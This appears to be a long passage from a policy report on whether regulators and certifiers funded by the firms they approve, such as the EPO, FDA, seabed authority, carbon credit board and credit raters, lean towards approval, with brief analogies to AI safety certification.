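The European Patent Office (EPO) examines applications on behalf of its member states. Its fees for search, examination, grant and renewal rose by 5% in April 2026, according to Forresters, a firm of patent attorneys. An applicant now pays €4,460 for filing, search, examination and the designation of countries before learning the result, and another €1,135 if the patent is granted. The EPO had last raised its fees two years earlier, according to Fish & Richardson's *European Patent Office to Raise Key Official Fees Effective April 1, 2026*.

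Under the fee rules in the EPO's *The European Patent Convention*, the office also charges renewal fees on pending applications, starting in the third year after filing. At the new rates, these are €725 for the third year, €885 for the fourth and €1,050 for the fifth. After grant, the owner of an ordinary European patent pays renewal fees to each country where the patent remains in force, and the national offices pass part of the money to the EPO.

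Suppose the owner would pay €1,050 a year in total whether the application is pending or the patent has been granted, and the EPO's share after grant is half. The EPO would then receive €1,050 a year from a pending application, €525 from a granted patent and nothing from a refused application. It would have a financial reason to grant rather than refuse, but also to delay the grant. The US office does not have this reason for delay because it collects no renewal fees until after a grant.

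Since 2023 applicants have also been able to choose a unitary patent, a single patent covering all participating countries. According to the EPO, owners registered some 28,100 of the roughly 109,520 European patents published in 2024 as unitary. The EPO collects the renewal fees for unitary patents and gives the participating states a share. The *Report of the EPO Finances Committee* from epi, the professional body of European patent attorneys, notes that the system has needed more staff time than expected. The extra cost comes out of the states' share, so it does not affect the EPO's finances.

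This sharing makes it less certain that governments can restrain a fee-funded office. The member states set the EPO's fees through its Administrative Council, but they also receive money from the patents it grants. A government that pressed for more refusals might reduce its own patent office's income, though it might still press for them if bad patents were hurting its companies.

Some of the companies that pay the EPO have complained that it is not strict enough. Company lawyers in a group called the Industry Patent Quality Charter accused it of putting fast grants ahead of full search and examination, according to Managing IP's *EPO under fire from staff reps amid IPQC criticisms*. A committee representing the EPO's staff supported them. Staff may have their own reasons to want more time for each case, but the companies' complaint is harder to explain if payers simply want leniency. Companies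 want their own patents granted quickly, but they also want the EPO to examine their competitors' applications thoroughly.

The EPO says it already has checks, including a Patent Quality Charter published in 2022, panels of outside stakeholders and a survey of more than 8,000 users. It also says it recruited 108 examiners in 2025. A survey of users is a poor test of whether the office grants patents too readily, because it leaves out most of the consumers who would pay higher prices for products covered by weak patents. A better test would be to have independent examiners repeat a random sample of examinations, as the engineering colleges repeated pollution readings in Gujarat.

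### Who bargains over drug fees?

Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) in 1992 so that drug companies would help pay for the FDA's reviews. A company pays one fee when it submits an application, whatever the outcome, and a yearly fee for each eligible product after approval. For fiscal year 2025, an application with clinical data cost $4.3 million and the yearly fee was just over $400,000, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. User fees of all kinds supply about half of the FDA's budget.

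A formula in the law sets the total that the FDA aims to collect in PDUFA fees, which is $1.556 billion for 2026, according to FDA's *Five-Year Financial Plan*. Yearly fees are supposed to provide 80% of this, or about $1.245 billion, which the agency divides among the expected payers. If 3,000 products were liable, each would owe about $415,000. With 100 more products, each would owe about $402,000. The FDA would collect the same amount, although its reliance on yearly fees seems at first to give it an even stronger reason to approve than the US patent office has.

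The agency may collect more than planned if it underestimates the number of products. But it must lower its fees when its reserves would exceed 14 weeks of spending, so it cannot keep accumulating money by approving more drugs. An approval-based fee therefore creates much less pressure to approve when the law fixes the total. This would work less well for a certifier with very few clients. If three AI developers shared a fixed bill equally and one lost its certificate, the bill for each of the others would rise by half.

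Drug companies have more influence over the fee programme as a whole. Congress authorises it for five years at a time, and the current authorisation expires on September 30, 2027. BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's trade association, notes that the FDA will lose its authority to collect the fees if Congress does not renew the programme. Before each renewal, the agency negotiates with the industry over a "commitment letter" that sets out its goals for the next five years, so the companies help decide what the agency promises in return for their fees.

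In the latest round of this bargaining, the Trump administration wanted more early drug trials in the United States. The first plan was to charge companies $10 million for conducting a drug's first human trial abroad. By April 2026 industry negotiators appeared to have replaced this penalty with a $2 million discount for domestic trials, according to BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026). The published version would halve the fee for applications that included data from at least one early trial in the United States, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). Congress still has to approve the changes.

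The industry also examines the agency's spending. *PDUFA VIII* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that in February industry negotiators asked why payroll costs under the programme had risen in 2025 despite staff cuts. The FDA's accounts show an increase from $918 million to $972 million. The question is reasonable for any funder, and taxpayers' representatives might ask it too. Patient and consumer groups meet separately with the FDA. At a meeting in April, they raised concerns about public health outcomes, transparency and independent researchers' access to data, according to the FDA's minutes (2026).

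The FDA may collect the fees only while public funding stays above a set level, so Congress keeps some control. American Action Forum, a think tank, calls this rule a key guardrail. The rule stops Congress from replacing public funding with the industry's money. If Congress cut the agency's budget far enough, the agency could lose the fees too, so they do not make it independent of the government.

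The European Medicines Agency gets about 90% of its budget from fees. Under EU rules that took effect in January 2025, its charges follow the estimated cost of the work more closely. The agency relies heavily on experts from national regulators, which receive part of the fees, and the European Commission makes the final decision on each medicine. When charges cover the cost of an assessment, the agency has less need to make up losses through approvals, a problem the US patent office had. Some of that need remains because the agency also collects yearly fees on authorised medicines.

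### Do deadlines make medicines less safe?

In return for the fees, the FDA promises to review applications on time. It aims to meet most of its deadlines in at least 90% of cases. For applications received in fiscal year 2024, it met all ten of its review goals, according to its *Performance Report to Congress*. An on-time refusal counts towards these goals as much as an on-time approval. The FDA usually refuses by sending a "complete response", a letter that lists the application's deficiencies and allows the company to try again.

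According to the report's preliminary figures, the agency approved 76% of priority applications and 68% of standard ones in the first round of review. These rates don't show whether the agency was lenient, because companies may abandon their weaker drugs before applying.

Later safety problems are more informative. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and colleagues compared 97 drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with 216 other drugs. Severe safety problems emerged with 14% of the drugs approved near the deadline and 3% of the others, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress More Likely To Have Safety Problems Later*. A problem counted as severe if the company withdrew the drug for safety reasons or the drug received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label.

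The difference is large but depends on only 21 drugs, 14 of them approved near a deadline. If three of those 14 had belonged in the other group, the rates would have been about 12% and 5%. A black box warning also does not prove the approval was a mistake, because a drug with serious side effects may still be worth having.

Another possible explanation is that reviewers take longer over difficult drugs. These drugs would then be more likely both to reach the deadline and to cause problems later, even if the deadline did no harm. Carpenter cautioned that nobody could point to a single drug and say that two more months would have made the difference. He still questioned whether tying deadlines to user fees was the best way to speed up reviews.

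The FDA maintains that it has cut review times greatly without lowering its standards. BIO adds that the United States used to get new medicines later than other countries and is now routinely among the first. Patients benefit from receiving an effective drug a year earlier, so a few more safety problems would not show that the deadlines did more harm than good. But the industry wants quick reviews and the FDA needs Congress to renew the programme, so neither is impartial about the results.

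Even if the deadlines did cause harm, the FDA's dependence on fees would be only indirectly to blame. Congress could impose the same deadlines on a tax-funded agency, or let the FDA collect fees without promising any particular speed. But the companies agreed to pay in exchange for faster reviews. Their money may have influenced the speed of the agency's decisions but not the outcome.

### Pressure to approve and pressure to decide

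Approval rates alone cannot separate these two pressures. Suppose an office receives 100 applications, of which 60 deserve approval. If haste makes it misjudge one in ten of both the good and the bad applications, it will refuse six good ones and approve four bad ones. It will approve 58, close to the correct number despite ten mistakes. If the office instead favours approval and its ten mistakes are all bad applications approved, it will approve 70. The table shows other ways to tell the difference.

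| Evidence | If the office wants to approve | If the office wants to decide quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions just before a deadline | Mostly extra approvals | Extra approvals and extra refusals |
| Mistakes that a later review finds | Mostly wrong approvals | Mistakes in both directions |
| A longer deadline, with the same fees | Little change | Fewer mistakes |
| Lower fees on approval, with the same deadline | Fewer approvals | Little change |

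The table assumes that refusing takes as much work as approving. At the US patent office, refusing takes more work because the examiner has to make the case against the inventor, so an examiner who approves applications for lack of time may seem generous. At the FDA, the company has to show that its drug is safe and effective, so a reviewer who runs out of time can refuse and ask for more evidence. A refusal may still cause the reviewer more trouble than an approval, especially if patients are waiting for the drug. But who bears the burden of proof should affect which mistakes a rushed office makes.

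For patents, the best evidence points to some pressure to approve, because grants shifted towards the applicants and fields that brought in more money. For US medicines, the fixed revenue target makes such pressure less likely, and Carpenter's results are more consistent with haste. But his comparison leaves out refusals. If the FDA also wrongly refused more drugs just before its deadlines, that would support haste as the explanation. Wrongful refusals are hard to find, because a drug that never reaches the market leaves no safety record.

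The proposed changes to PDUFA could provide better evidence. If an inspection found problems at a factory, the FDA could extend the deadline once, by three months, to give the company time to respond. Researchers could compare applications that just qualified for the extension with similar ones that just missed it. According to Arnold & Porter, an outside contractor would also study the timing of approvals, refusals and missed deadlines since 2022. The study's stated purpose is to help reduce avoidable refusals and delays. Some refusals surely are avoidable, such as when a company could have fixed its factory earlier. But an agency that measures success by how few refusals it issues may come under pressure to approve drugs, even if its fees create no such pressure. To guard against this, the contractor could also track the safety of drugs the FDA approved close to a deadline.

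## International bodies funded by the firms they approve: seabed mining and carbon credits

The International Seabed Authority licenses companies to explore the deep ocean floor for minerals. Until 2025 it appeared to have a monopoly, like a patent office. Then a company with two of its contracts asked the US government for permission to mine many of the same areas. The Clean Development Mechanism, a UN scheme that certified carbon credits, had less trouble keeping the firms that paid it, and almost all of its funding came from them.

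Critics have accused both bodies of approving too much. One possible reason is that applicants fund them. Another is that governments created both bodies to get projects started, and some of those governments stood to gain from approvals.

### Mining the seabed and protecting it

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea makes the minerals of the international seabed the common heritage of humankind. The International Seabed Authority, based in Jamaica, has 172 members, according to Swissinfo's *Tiefseebergbau*. It must "organize, regulate, and control" mining for everyone's benefit, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) puts it, while also protecting the marine environment. These duties conflict because the Authority has no profits to share unless somebody mines, and mining might destroy ecosystems that scientists have barely studied.

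The Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts to 21 contractors, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). An exploration contract gives its holder the exclusive right to survey an area. Commercial mining would need a separate exploitation contract, and the Authority has not approved any.

A private company also needs a sponsoring state, a member that vouches for it and must supervise it. Sponsorship can be valuable to a small country because the Convention reserves some of the best-surveyed areas for developing states. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, holds its two contracts through subsidiaries that Nauru and Tonga sponsor. A sponsor is supposed to supervise its company, but it may also expect payments once mining begins.

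The Authority also has its own mining arm, the Enterprise, which has a small budget and does not yet mine. If the Enterprise ever starts mining, the Authority will regulate both its own business and that business's competitors.

### What contractors pay

Under the Authority's rules, an applicant for an exploration contract pays $500,000 to cover the cost of processing the application, and the Authority refunds whatever it does not spend. This is close to a pure application fee, which gives a body little reason to approve an application.

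Each contractor also owes a yearly charge for the supervision of its contract. The table shows how this charge has grown. The figures up to 2021 come from the International Seabed Authority's *Status of overhead charges for the administration and supervision of contracts* (2025). They are the charges recommended each year, some of which took effect later.

| Year | Contracts | Yearly charge per contract | Share of the budget |
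|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 11 | $47,000 | 7% |
| 2017 | 27 | $60,000 | 18% |
| 2019 | 29 | $60,000 | 18% |
| 2021 | 29 | $80,000 | 25% |
| 2027–28 | 31 | $100,000 | 20% |

The charge rises to $100,000 in January 2027, under a decision of the International Seabed Authority (2025). The secretariat expects the charge to bring in $6.2 million over the following two years, and member states have approved a budget of $30.7 million for that period. Members still provide most of the Authority's money, so it is not a fee-funded body.

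The yearly charge leaves no surplus either. The secretariat used staff time sheets to estimate that supervising 30 contracts costs $3.09 million a year, or $102,994 each. About $660,000 of this covers part of the cost of meetings at which the Authority's Council and its expert commission discuss contractors' work. So contractors help pay for the meetings where their applications are decided, and the number of supervisors grows with the number of contracts. But cancelling a contract would save the Authority about as much as it lost in fees.

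Royalties would change this. States have not agreed on a rate, but the payment models they have discussed typically start at about 2% of the value of the metal and rise to around 6% after some years. At those rates, a single mine producing metal worth $1 billion a year would pay the Authority about $20 million a year at first and $60 million later, more than its whole budget of about $15 million a year for 2027–28.

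The Authority's members would gain too. According to its budget proposal, they have to pay its administrative costs only until it has enough money from other sources (International Seabed Authority, 2026). The Convention also allows them to share what remains after those costs. If they never approve a mine, they will go on paying dues indefinitely. European governments are in a similar position, since they receive part of the renewal fees on the patents their shared office grants.

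As at WIPO, governments decide how much the regulator can do, and so far the expected income has not made them generous. Leticia Carvalho, the Secretary-General, asked for $37.9 million for 2027–28 and called this the minimum the Authority needed to prepare for mining, because "institutional readiness must precede revenue flows". The Finance Committee, a group of experts that reviews the budget, had her submit a smaller one. The revision kept the posts in the unit that checks contractors' compliance but cut the money for developing the mining rules from $1.3 million to $861,000.

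Many members also pay late. By mid-June 2026, members had paid $7.3 million of their dues for the year and still owed $3.5 million, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Report of the Finance Committee* (2026). Forty-nine members had been in arrears for at least two years, and six had never paid anything. Those six owed only $91,263 in total, so unpaid dues are a nuisance but do not threaten the Authority's survival.

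### The accusations under Michael Lodge

Michael Lodge, a British lawyer, was Secretary-General from 2017 to 2024. Critics accused him of siding with the industry, particularly The Metals Company. In 2018 he appeared in a promotional video for the company, then called DeepGreen. *Secret Data, Tiny Islands and a Quest for Treasure on the Ocean Floor* (2022), by the New York Times reporter Eric Lipton, reported, based on emails and other internal documents, that from 2007 the Authority had given mining executives data identifying some of the most valuable areas reserved for developing countries. The Metals Company later gained access to such areas through its sponsors.

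The Authority denied wrongdoing and said it had shared the data lawfully. If it is right, the documents may show that the rules favoured companies too much, rather than that officials broke the rules. Either way, the data was valuable, and other firms that might have worked with developing countries may not have had the same chance. But the contacts began ten years before Lodge became Secretary-General and six years before the Authority introduced its yearly charge, so the charge cannot explain how they started.

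In 2023 Franziska Brantner, a German state secretary, complained to Lodge in a letter that he had taken sides against governments that wanted to move more slowly. He rejected the accusation and said that the secretariat was neutral. The timetable mattered then because Nauru had invoked a treaty clause in 2021 that gave the Council two years to finish the mining rules. If the Council missed the deadline, it would have to consider applications to mine without them. Nauru's request did far more to hurry the Authority than the fees its contractor paid. The Council missed the deadline but did not approve any mining.

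Kiribati, which had sponsored another of The Metals Company's partners, nominated Lodge for a third term. According to Lipton's *Fight Over Seabed Agency Leadership Turns Nasty* (2024), Kiribati's ambassador suggested that Lodge's rival Carvalho, a Brazilian oceanographer, withdraw in return for a senior post at the Authority. Lodge denied any part in the offer. Carvalho won by 79 votes to 34.

This evidence shows that the secretariat was close to one contractor, but it is weaker evidence of capture, meaning a lasting bias in decisions. Critics point out that the Authority had never rejected an exploration application. But many applicants were government agencies with the money and expertise to qualify, and some weak candidates may never have applied.

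### The mining code after Lodge

Carvalho, who took office in January 2025, has argued that the best response to companies that act outside the Authority is to finish the rules, known as the mining code. The Authority had promised a code by the end of 2026, but talks in July ended without one, and the Council will resume them in March 2027, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026). States still disagree about how to share the benefits, whether to adopt detailed standards at the same time as the code, and whether the code should cover only the metal-rich nodules that lie on flat seabed. Negotiators did make progress on test mining, regional environmental plans and rules against monopolies, according to IISD's *Complexity and controversy dominate talks on deep seabed exploitation rules*.

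Many members want delay. Forty-six countries now support a moratorium, according to Oceanographic Magazine's *Campaigners accuse ISA of enabling destructive deep-sea industry*. Members have not adopted a mining code in the twelve years since work on it began, which suggests that contractors do not control the Authority. Contractors may instead influence smaller decisions. In July members gave contractors provisional observer status, which lets them attend meetings in their own right, and again postponed a review of how well the Authority serves its purpose.

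Complaints about openness have continued under the new leader. In July the Finance Committee expressed "grave concern" at some of the secretariat's answers to its questions. It also objected that the secretariat seemed to have changed staff posts without the approval members had asked for, and it wanted a separate budget line for 19 legal cases brought by dismissed employees. These disputes are between the secretariat and the states that fund it, and they have no obvious connection to contractors' money.

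### The Metals Company's American route

The United States never joined the Convention. The Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980 lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license American companies to explore and mine the international seabed. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to speed up its reviews, and The Metals Company applied that month through an American subsidiary.

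NOAA then changed its rules so that a company could apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit together. The subsidiary applied for both on 22 January 2026, the day after the new rule took effect. Its application covers about 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific, up from the 25,000 it had first proposed to mine, according to The Metals Company's *NOAA Publishes TMC USA's Consolidated Application for an Exploration License* (2026).

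By mid-November 2026 NOAA had not granted a permit. It had postponed its expected decision on whether to certify the application from the end of October to mid-December, according to PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026). Certification would only move the application to an environmental review, which comes before a final decision. NOAA has already certified a second application, for exploration only, in another area. Conservation groups sued over that decision in September, arguing that NOAA had not released the studies behind it, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).

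The company still holds an exploration contract with the Authority, however, through its Nauru-sponsored subsidiary. In July the Council extended that contract by five years after finding that the subsidiary met all the criteria for renewal. Meanwhile the Authority is investigating, now with no deadline, whether the American applications breach the company's contracts. Two of the company's subsidiaries challenged the inquiry at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. On 18 July the tribunal let it continue but told the Authority to respect the companies' right to a fair process.

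Losing The Metals Company would hardly affect the Authority's present income. The company's two contracts will bring in $200,000 a year from 2027, about 1.3% of the Authority's budget. But the company is the contractor closest to commercial mining. If it produced $1 billion of metal a year under an American permit, and the Authority's royalty would otherwise have been 6%, the Authority would forgo $60 million a year, 300 times the charges on the two contracts. Payer concentration is therefore low in the Authority's present income but very high in the income it hopes for.

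Other contractors may also ask for easier terms once they see that a rival can turn to another regulator. Such certification shopping could weaken the Authority even if contractors paid it nothing, because its members want royalties and do not want it to become irrelevant. The July extension looks like a concession made for that reason. Greenpeace said the extension called into question the Authority's ability to enforce its own rules. But the Council may have felt bound to renew a contract whose holder had met the criteria, especially while the company was in court over its treatment.

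A permit from a more willing regulator may also be worth less. Lawyers dispute whether the American law is compatible with international law, and *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (Legal 500, 2026) describes growing legal risks for companies that rely on it. A bank or customer in a country that recognises the Authority might refuse to deal with such a company. That would explain why The Metals Company wants to keep its old contracts while it seeks new permits.

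The American agency, part of the Department of Commerce, is a useful comparison because most of its money comes from Congress. Its undersecretary, Erik Noble, said at an industry conference that its mandate includes facilitating commercial activity. According to van Dyke, in *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*, Noble promised a first mining permit within a year, although the agency had not finished reviewing any application. Van Dyke writes in support of the industry and welcomed the promise. A regulator can evidently lean towards approval because its government wants the industry to exist, even if it doesn't need the applicants' money.

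### How carbon credits earned their keep

The Clean Development Mechanism began with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that set emission targets for rich countries but not poor ones. A company could build a wind farm in India, for example, and earn a credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide the project kept out of the atmosphere. Governments and companies in rich countries bought these credits and counted them towards their own targets. The mechanism issued more than two billion credits.

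A project had to be "additional", meaning that it would not have gone ahead without the income from credits. The developer wrote a plan and hired a validator, a private firm accredited by the mechanism's Executive Board, to check it. If the validator approved, the Board registered the project automatically after eight weeks unless a country involved or at least three Board members asked for a review. Once the project was running, the developer also chose and paid a validation firm to check how much it had cut emissions, and the Board issued the credits.

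The Board charged $0.10 for each of the first 15,000 credits that a project received in a year and $0.20 for each one after that. The annual charge for a project that earned a million credits a year was therefore $198,500. The developer paid the first year's charge when it applied for registration, and the Board returned all but $30,000 if it refused the application. Over ten years, the Board would earn nearly $2 million from registering such a project, compared with $30,000 from refusing it. The mechanism thus combined both arrangements that critics of fees worry about, since the public body earned more by approving projects and the private firms that checked them competed for clients who could replace them.

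### Suspended validators

The Board did punish validators. In November 2008 it suspended Det Norske Veritas, a Norwegian company and then the largest validator, after a spot check found problems with its reviews and its staff's qualifications. It suspended the Swiss-owned firm SGS in September 2009 for similar reasons. In March 2010 it suspended TÜV SÜD of Germany, in part because the firm had approved projects despite its own doubts. It also partially suspended a Korean validator that month.

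These decisions suggest that an overseer will sometimes act against a large certifier even when there are few others. They also suggest that a body paid per credit will not always protect its income, since the suspensions slowed the supply of new projects. But the penalties were mild. Det Norske Veritas and SGS resumed work within about three months, and neither lost its accreditation permanently.

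The Board could check whether a validator had trained its staff and kept proper records. It had much more trouble checking whether a validator had reached the right answer, because nobody could observe what would have happened without the credits. Suppose a company wants to build a dam and normally requires a return of at least 10%. It calculates that the dam will earn 9.5% without credits and 10.5% with them, so the dam appears to be additional. If the company had assumed a slightly higher electricity price, the return without credits would have exceeded 10% and the dam would have failed the test. A validator could accept either assumption without breaking a rule.

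### Did the projects cut emissions?

In 2016 the Öko-Institut, a German research organisation, led a study for the European Commission called *How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?* Cames and colleagues examined whether credits from the main types of project brought in enough money to affect the decision to invest, and whether the rules overstated emission reductions. They concluded that 85% of the projects covered, and 73% of the credits those projects could supply between 2013 and 2020, had a low likelihood of being both additional and not over-estimated. Only 2% of projects and 7% of credits had a high likelihood.

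The percentages, including the 85%, are judgements about types of project, not findings that particular projects were worthless. A wind farm typically earned far more from electricity than from credits, especially after credit prices collapsed in 2012. It is therefore doubtful that companies built most wind farms because of the credits, though they may have built a few for that reason.

Calel and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion using a different method in *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?* They looked for Indian wind farms that received credits but seemed more profitable than farms companies had built without credits. They estimated that at least 52% of the credits went to projects that would very likely have gone ahead anyway. The true share could be higher because this method identifies only the clearest cases, but the study covers only one technology in one country.

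Lenient validators may have contributed to these failures, but neither study compared validators chosen by developers with assigned ones, as the Gujarat experiment did. Much of the trouble came from the rules that every validator had to apply. A central payment pool would have stopped developers from choosing their validators, but honest validators would still have had to approve wind farms that passed a weak test.

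Buyers had little reason to complain either. A factory owner who buys a faulty boiler suffers when it breaks down, but a power company could use a worthless credit to meet its legal target just as well as a good one, and wanted it to be cheap. Both buyer and seller gained, while everyone affected by climate change was harmed. Validators therefore risked little damage to their reputations by approving bad credits, and the same could be true of those who issue AI safety certificates that customers need only to satisfy a law.

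### What the Paris mechanism changed

The Paris Agreement of 2015 created a successor to the Clean Development Mechanism. It is now called the Paris Agreement Crediting Mechanism, and it has a Supervisory Body in place of the old Executive Board. Developers still hire their own validators, and the new body still charges for registering projects and issuing credits. Governments funded some of its early work from reserves the old mechanism had built up by charging projects.

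The main changes are to how credits are calculated. A developer must now compare its project with a baseline below business as usual (the emissions that would occur if nothing changed). Suppose a factory would normally emit 100,000 tonnes and a project cuts this to 60,000. The old rules might have allowed 40,000 credits. If the new baseline is 90,000 tonnes, the developer gets 30,000 credits, which leaves some room for error. The mechanism also cancels 2% of credits and sets aside 5% to help poorer countries adapt to climate change.

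Another change gives the government of the country hosting a project a reason to want strict checks. Under Kyoto, developing countries had no targets, so they lost nothing when projects on their territory sold worthless credits. They now have targets. If a government authorises a credit for use towards another country's target, it has to add the credited tonne back to its own emissions, so a false credit leaves it with an extra tonne to cut. This is a little like Weil's proposal to make insurers pay for AI developers' accidents, because somebody involved in the approval bears a loss if it is wrong. The incentive is weak in a country whose target is so easy that it can spare the tonnes, and it doesn't apply to credits that the government hasn't authorised for such use.

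### Mandates, secrecy and governments

Both bodies would still have faced some pressure to approve projects even if member states had paid all their costs from the start. Diplomats designed the Clean Development Mechanism to make Kyoto's targets cheaper for rich countries and to bring investment to poor ones, and it could do neither without issuing many credits. Diplomats likewise wrote the seabed convention on the assumption that mining would eventually happen.

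There is some evidence that governments influenced the carbon board directly. *What determines UN approval of greenhouse gas emission reduction projects in developing countries?* (Flues et al., 2010) analysed the board's decisions on projects and on methods for calculating credits. Quality mattered, but the results suggest that an application also had a better chance if a country with an interest in it had a seat on the board. All projects paid fees on the same scale, so fees do not easily explain this difference.

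At the Seabed Authority, the voting rules also favour applicants. Its Legal and Technical Commission, a group of experts, examines each plan of work. If the commission recommends approval, the Council can reject the plan only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in each of its voting groups. If all 36 Council members vote, a plan that 23 of them oppose still passes. Some members of the commission have worked for contractors or for the governments backing them, and because the commission usually meets in private, outsiders cannot easily tell whether this affects its advice.

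Replacing contractors' charges with dues would leave all of this in place. Open meetings and a rule that applicants must win a majority would probably do more to restrain approvals, and would cost very little. Royalties, however, would make the Authority's whole budget depend on a few mines. States could limit this conflict of interest by continuing to pay for supervision from dues. Alternatively, they could fix the regulator's budget in advance, as Congress fixes the total that the FDA collects from drug companies, and send all royalties to a separate fund. States would still want the royalties for themselves, but inspectors would not lose their jobs if they closed a mine.

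## What happens when rated firms choose the rater: credit ratings

Governments wanted the seabed and carbon bodies to approve projects, which makes it hard to tell how much the fees mattered. Credit rating agencies are private companies with no such mandate. In 1974 one of them switched from charging investors to charging the companies it rated, while its main rival kept charging as before. The switch provides an unusually direct test of whether ratings depend on who pays for them.

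### Why issuers pay

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. On Standard & Poor's (S&P) scale, AAA is the best grade and D means default. Grades of BBB− or better count as "investment grade", and lower ones as speculative or "junk". A company with a good rating can borrow more cheaply.

Agencies at first charged the investors who read their ratings. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) cite an observation that agencies switched to charging issuers around the time cheap photocopying spread. Subscribers could now copy the ratings for people who hadn't paid. An issuer will still pay for a rating that everyone can read for free, because it gains from a good one. In 2008 S&P charged up to 0.0425% of the value of most corporate bond issues, which is at most $212,500 for a $500 million bond. A rating that lowered that bond's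 interest rate by a tenth of a percentage point would save the issuer $500,000 a year.

Regulation added to the demand for ratings. Banks and insurers must hold more capital against bonds with lower ratings, and many pension funds can buy only investment-grade bonds, so these funds need the rating even if they don't trust it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also decides which agencies' ratings count for these purposes, which may have kept competitors out.

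Ratings are more than a legal formality, however. In 1909, when no regulation depended on ratings, John Moody published grades for most listed American railroad bonds. In *The Value of Ratings*, Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2023) find that yields rose on the bonds he graded lower than their market prices implied, so investors evidently valued his opinion. But Bernstein and colleagues point out that modern ratings could move prices even if they contained no information, because regulated investors have to follow them.

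### S&P's switch in 1974

Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While S&P still charged investors, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. A recession or a change in the kind of company issuing bonds should have affected both agencies' ratings, so it would not explain why S&P's rose relative to Moody's.

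S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. The higher ratings lowered the interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, saving the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. Jiang and colleagues report that the increase was limited to bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or had lower credit quality. A general change in S&P's methods would not easily explain that pattern.

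This is good evidence that payment had a modest effect. It does not show that the new ratings were less accurate, since S&P may have been too strict before. The switch required issuers to pay S&P and also let them withhold business from it. As in Gujarat, payment and choice changed together, so we cannot tell from the study which mattered more.

### Fitch becomes a serious rival

For decades Moody's and S&P dominated the market, and many policymakers thought that more competition would improve ratings. A smaller agency, Fitch, then grew through mergers. In the median industry, it issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third in 2007. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, and Becker and Milbourn used this difference to test how competition affected the ratings that Moody's and S&P issued between 1995 and 2006.

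Ratings became more generous where Fitch gained market share. When its share rose by 14 percentage points, about one company in five received a rating one notch higher, such as A instead of A−. When Becker and Milbourn compared each company only with itself over time, the figure fell to one in nine. For individual bonds, it was one in 17.

Ratings also became less informative. Where Fitch's share was low, companies with junk ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with investment-grade ratings, compared with 2.2 times where its share was high. Ratings there explained less of the difference between bond yields.

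Certification shopping probably wasn't the main reason Moody's and S&P raised their ratings. Both rated essentially all publicly issued US corporate bonds, even if the issuer refused to pay, so a company could not suppress a bad rating from either and could only add one from Fitch. Until July 2005, a leading bond index used the lower rating when Moody's and S&P disagreed, so a bond with one investment-grade and one junk rating counted as junk. The index then switched to the middle of the three agencies' ratings, so a favourable rating from Fitch could lift such a bond into investment grade. But adding a Fitch rating would not explain the higher ratings from Moody's and S&P. Becker and Milbourn think competition reduced the future profits that had made a good reputation worth protecting.

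Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that differed in some other way. Becker and Milbourn tried to rule this out, for example by predicting Fitch's growth from its market share in 1995, before most of the changes. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examines Fitch's market share with more attention to unseen differences between industries. Becker and Milbourn's result is therefore less certain than the one from S&P's switch, where both agencies rated the same bonds.

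### How mortgage debt became AAA

The ratings that failed in 2007 and 2008 were mostly for structured products rather than ordinary corporate bonds. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO), one such product, is a pool of loans or bonds that a bank divides into slices called tranches. The lowest tranche bears the first losses, and the top one loses money only after losses have wiped out the tranches below it. A pool of mediocre loans can therefore support a large AAA tranche, provided the loans don't all fail together.

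Suppose a pool contains 100 loans of equal size, each with a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing. The top tranche is safe unless more than 30 default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of that is less than one in a million. If the loans would all default together, because of a fall in house prices, the chance is one in ten. The rating therefore depends heavily on an assumption about how closely the defaults are linked, which past data may not show.

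Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, obtained records of 916 CDOs from one of the three largest agencies. They compared the share of each CDO that the agency's own model classed as AAA with the share that the agency rated AAA. The two often differed, and in 84% of cases the agency rated more of the CDO AAA than its model supported. The average addition was 12.1% of the whole CDO.

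The additions were largest for the CDOs with the smallest AAA share under the model. In the lowest fifth, that share averaged 42.6%, and the agency added another 26.8 percentage points. In the highest fifth, it added almost nothing. Manager quality, insurance and other protections did not explain this. CDOs with larger additions later suffered worse downgrades, so the analysts do not seem to have been correcting the model with better information.

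The agency also relaxed its standard for AAA. In the published version of their study, Griffin and Tang (2012) report that until April 2007, 91.2% of AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's default standard for AA, the next category down. After they adjusted for both problems, the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating.

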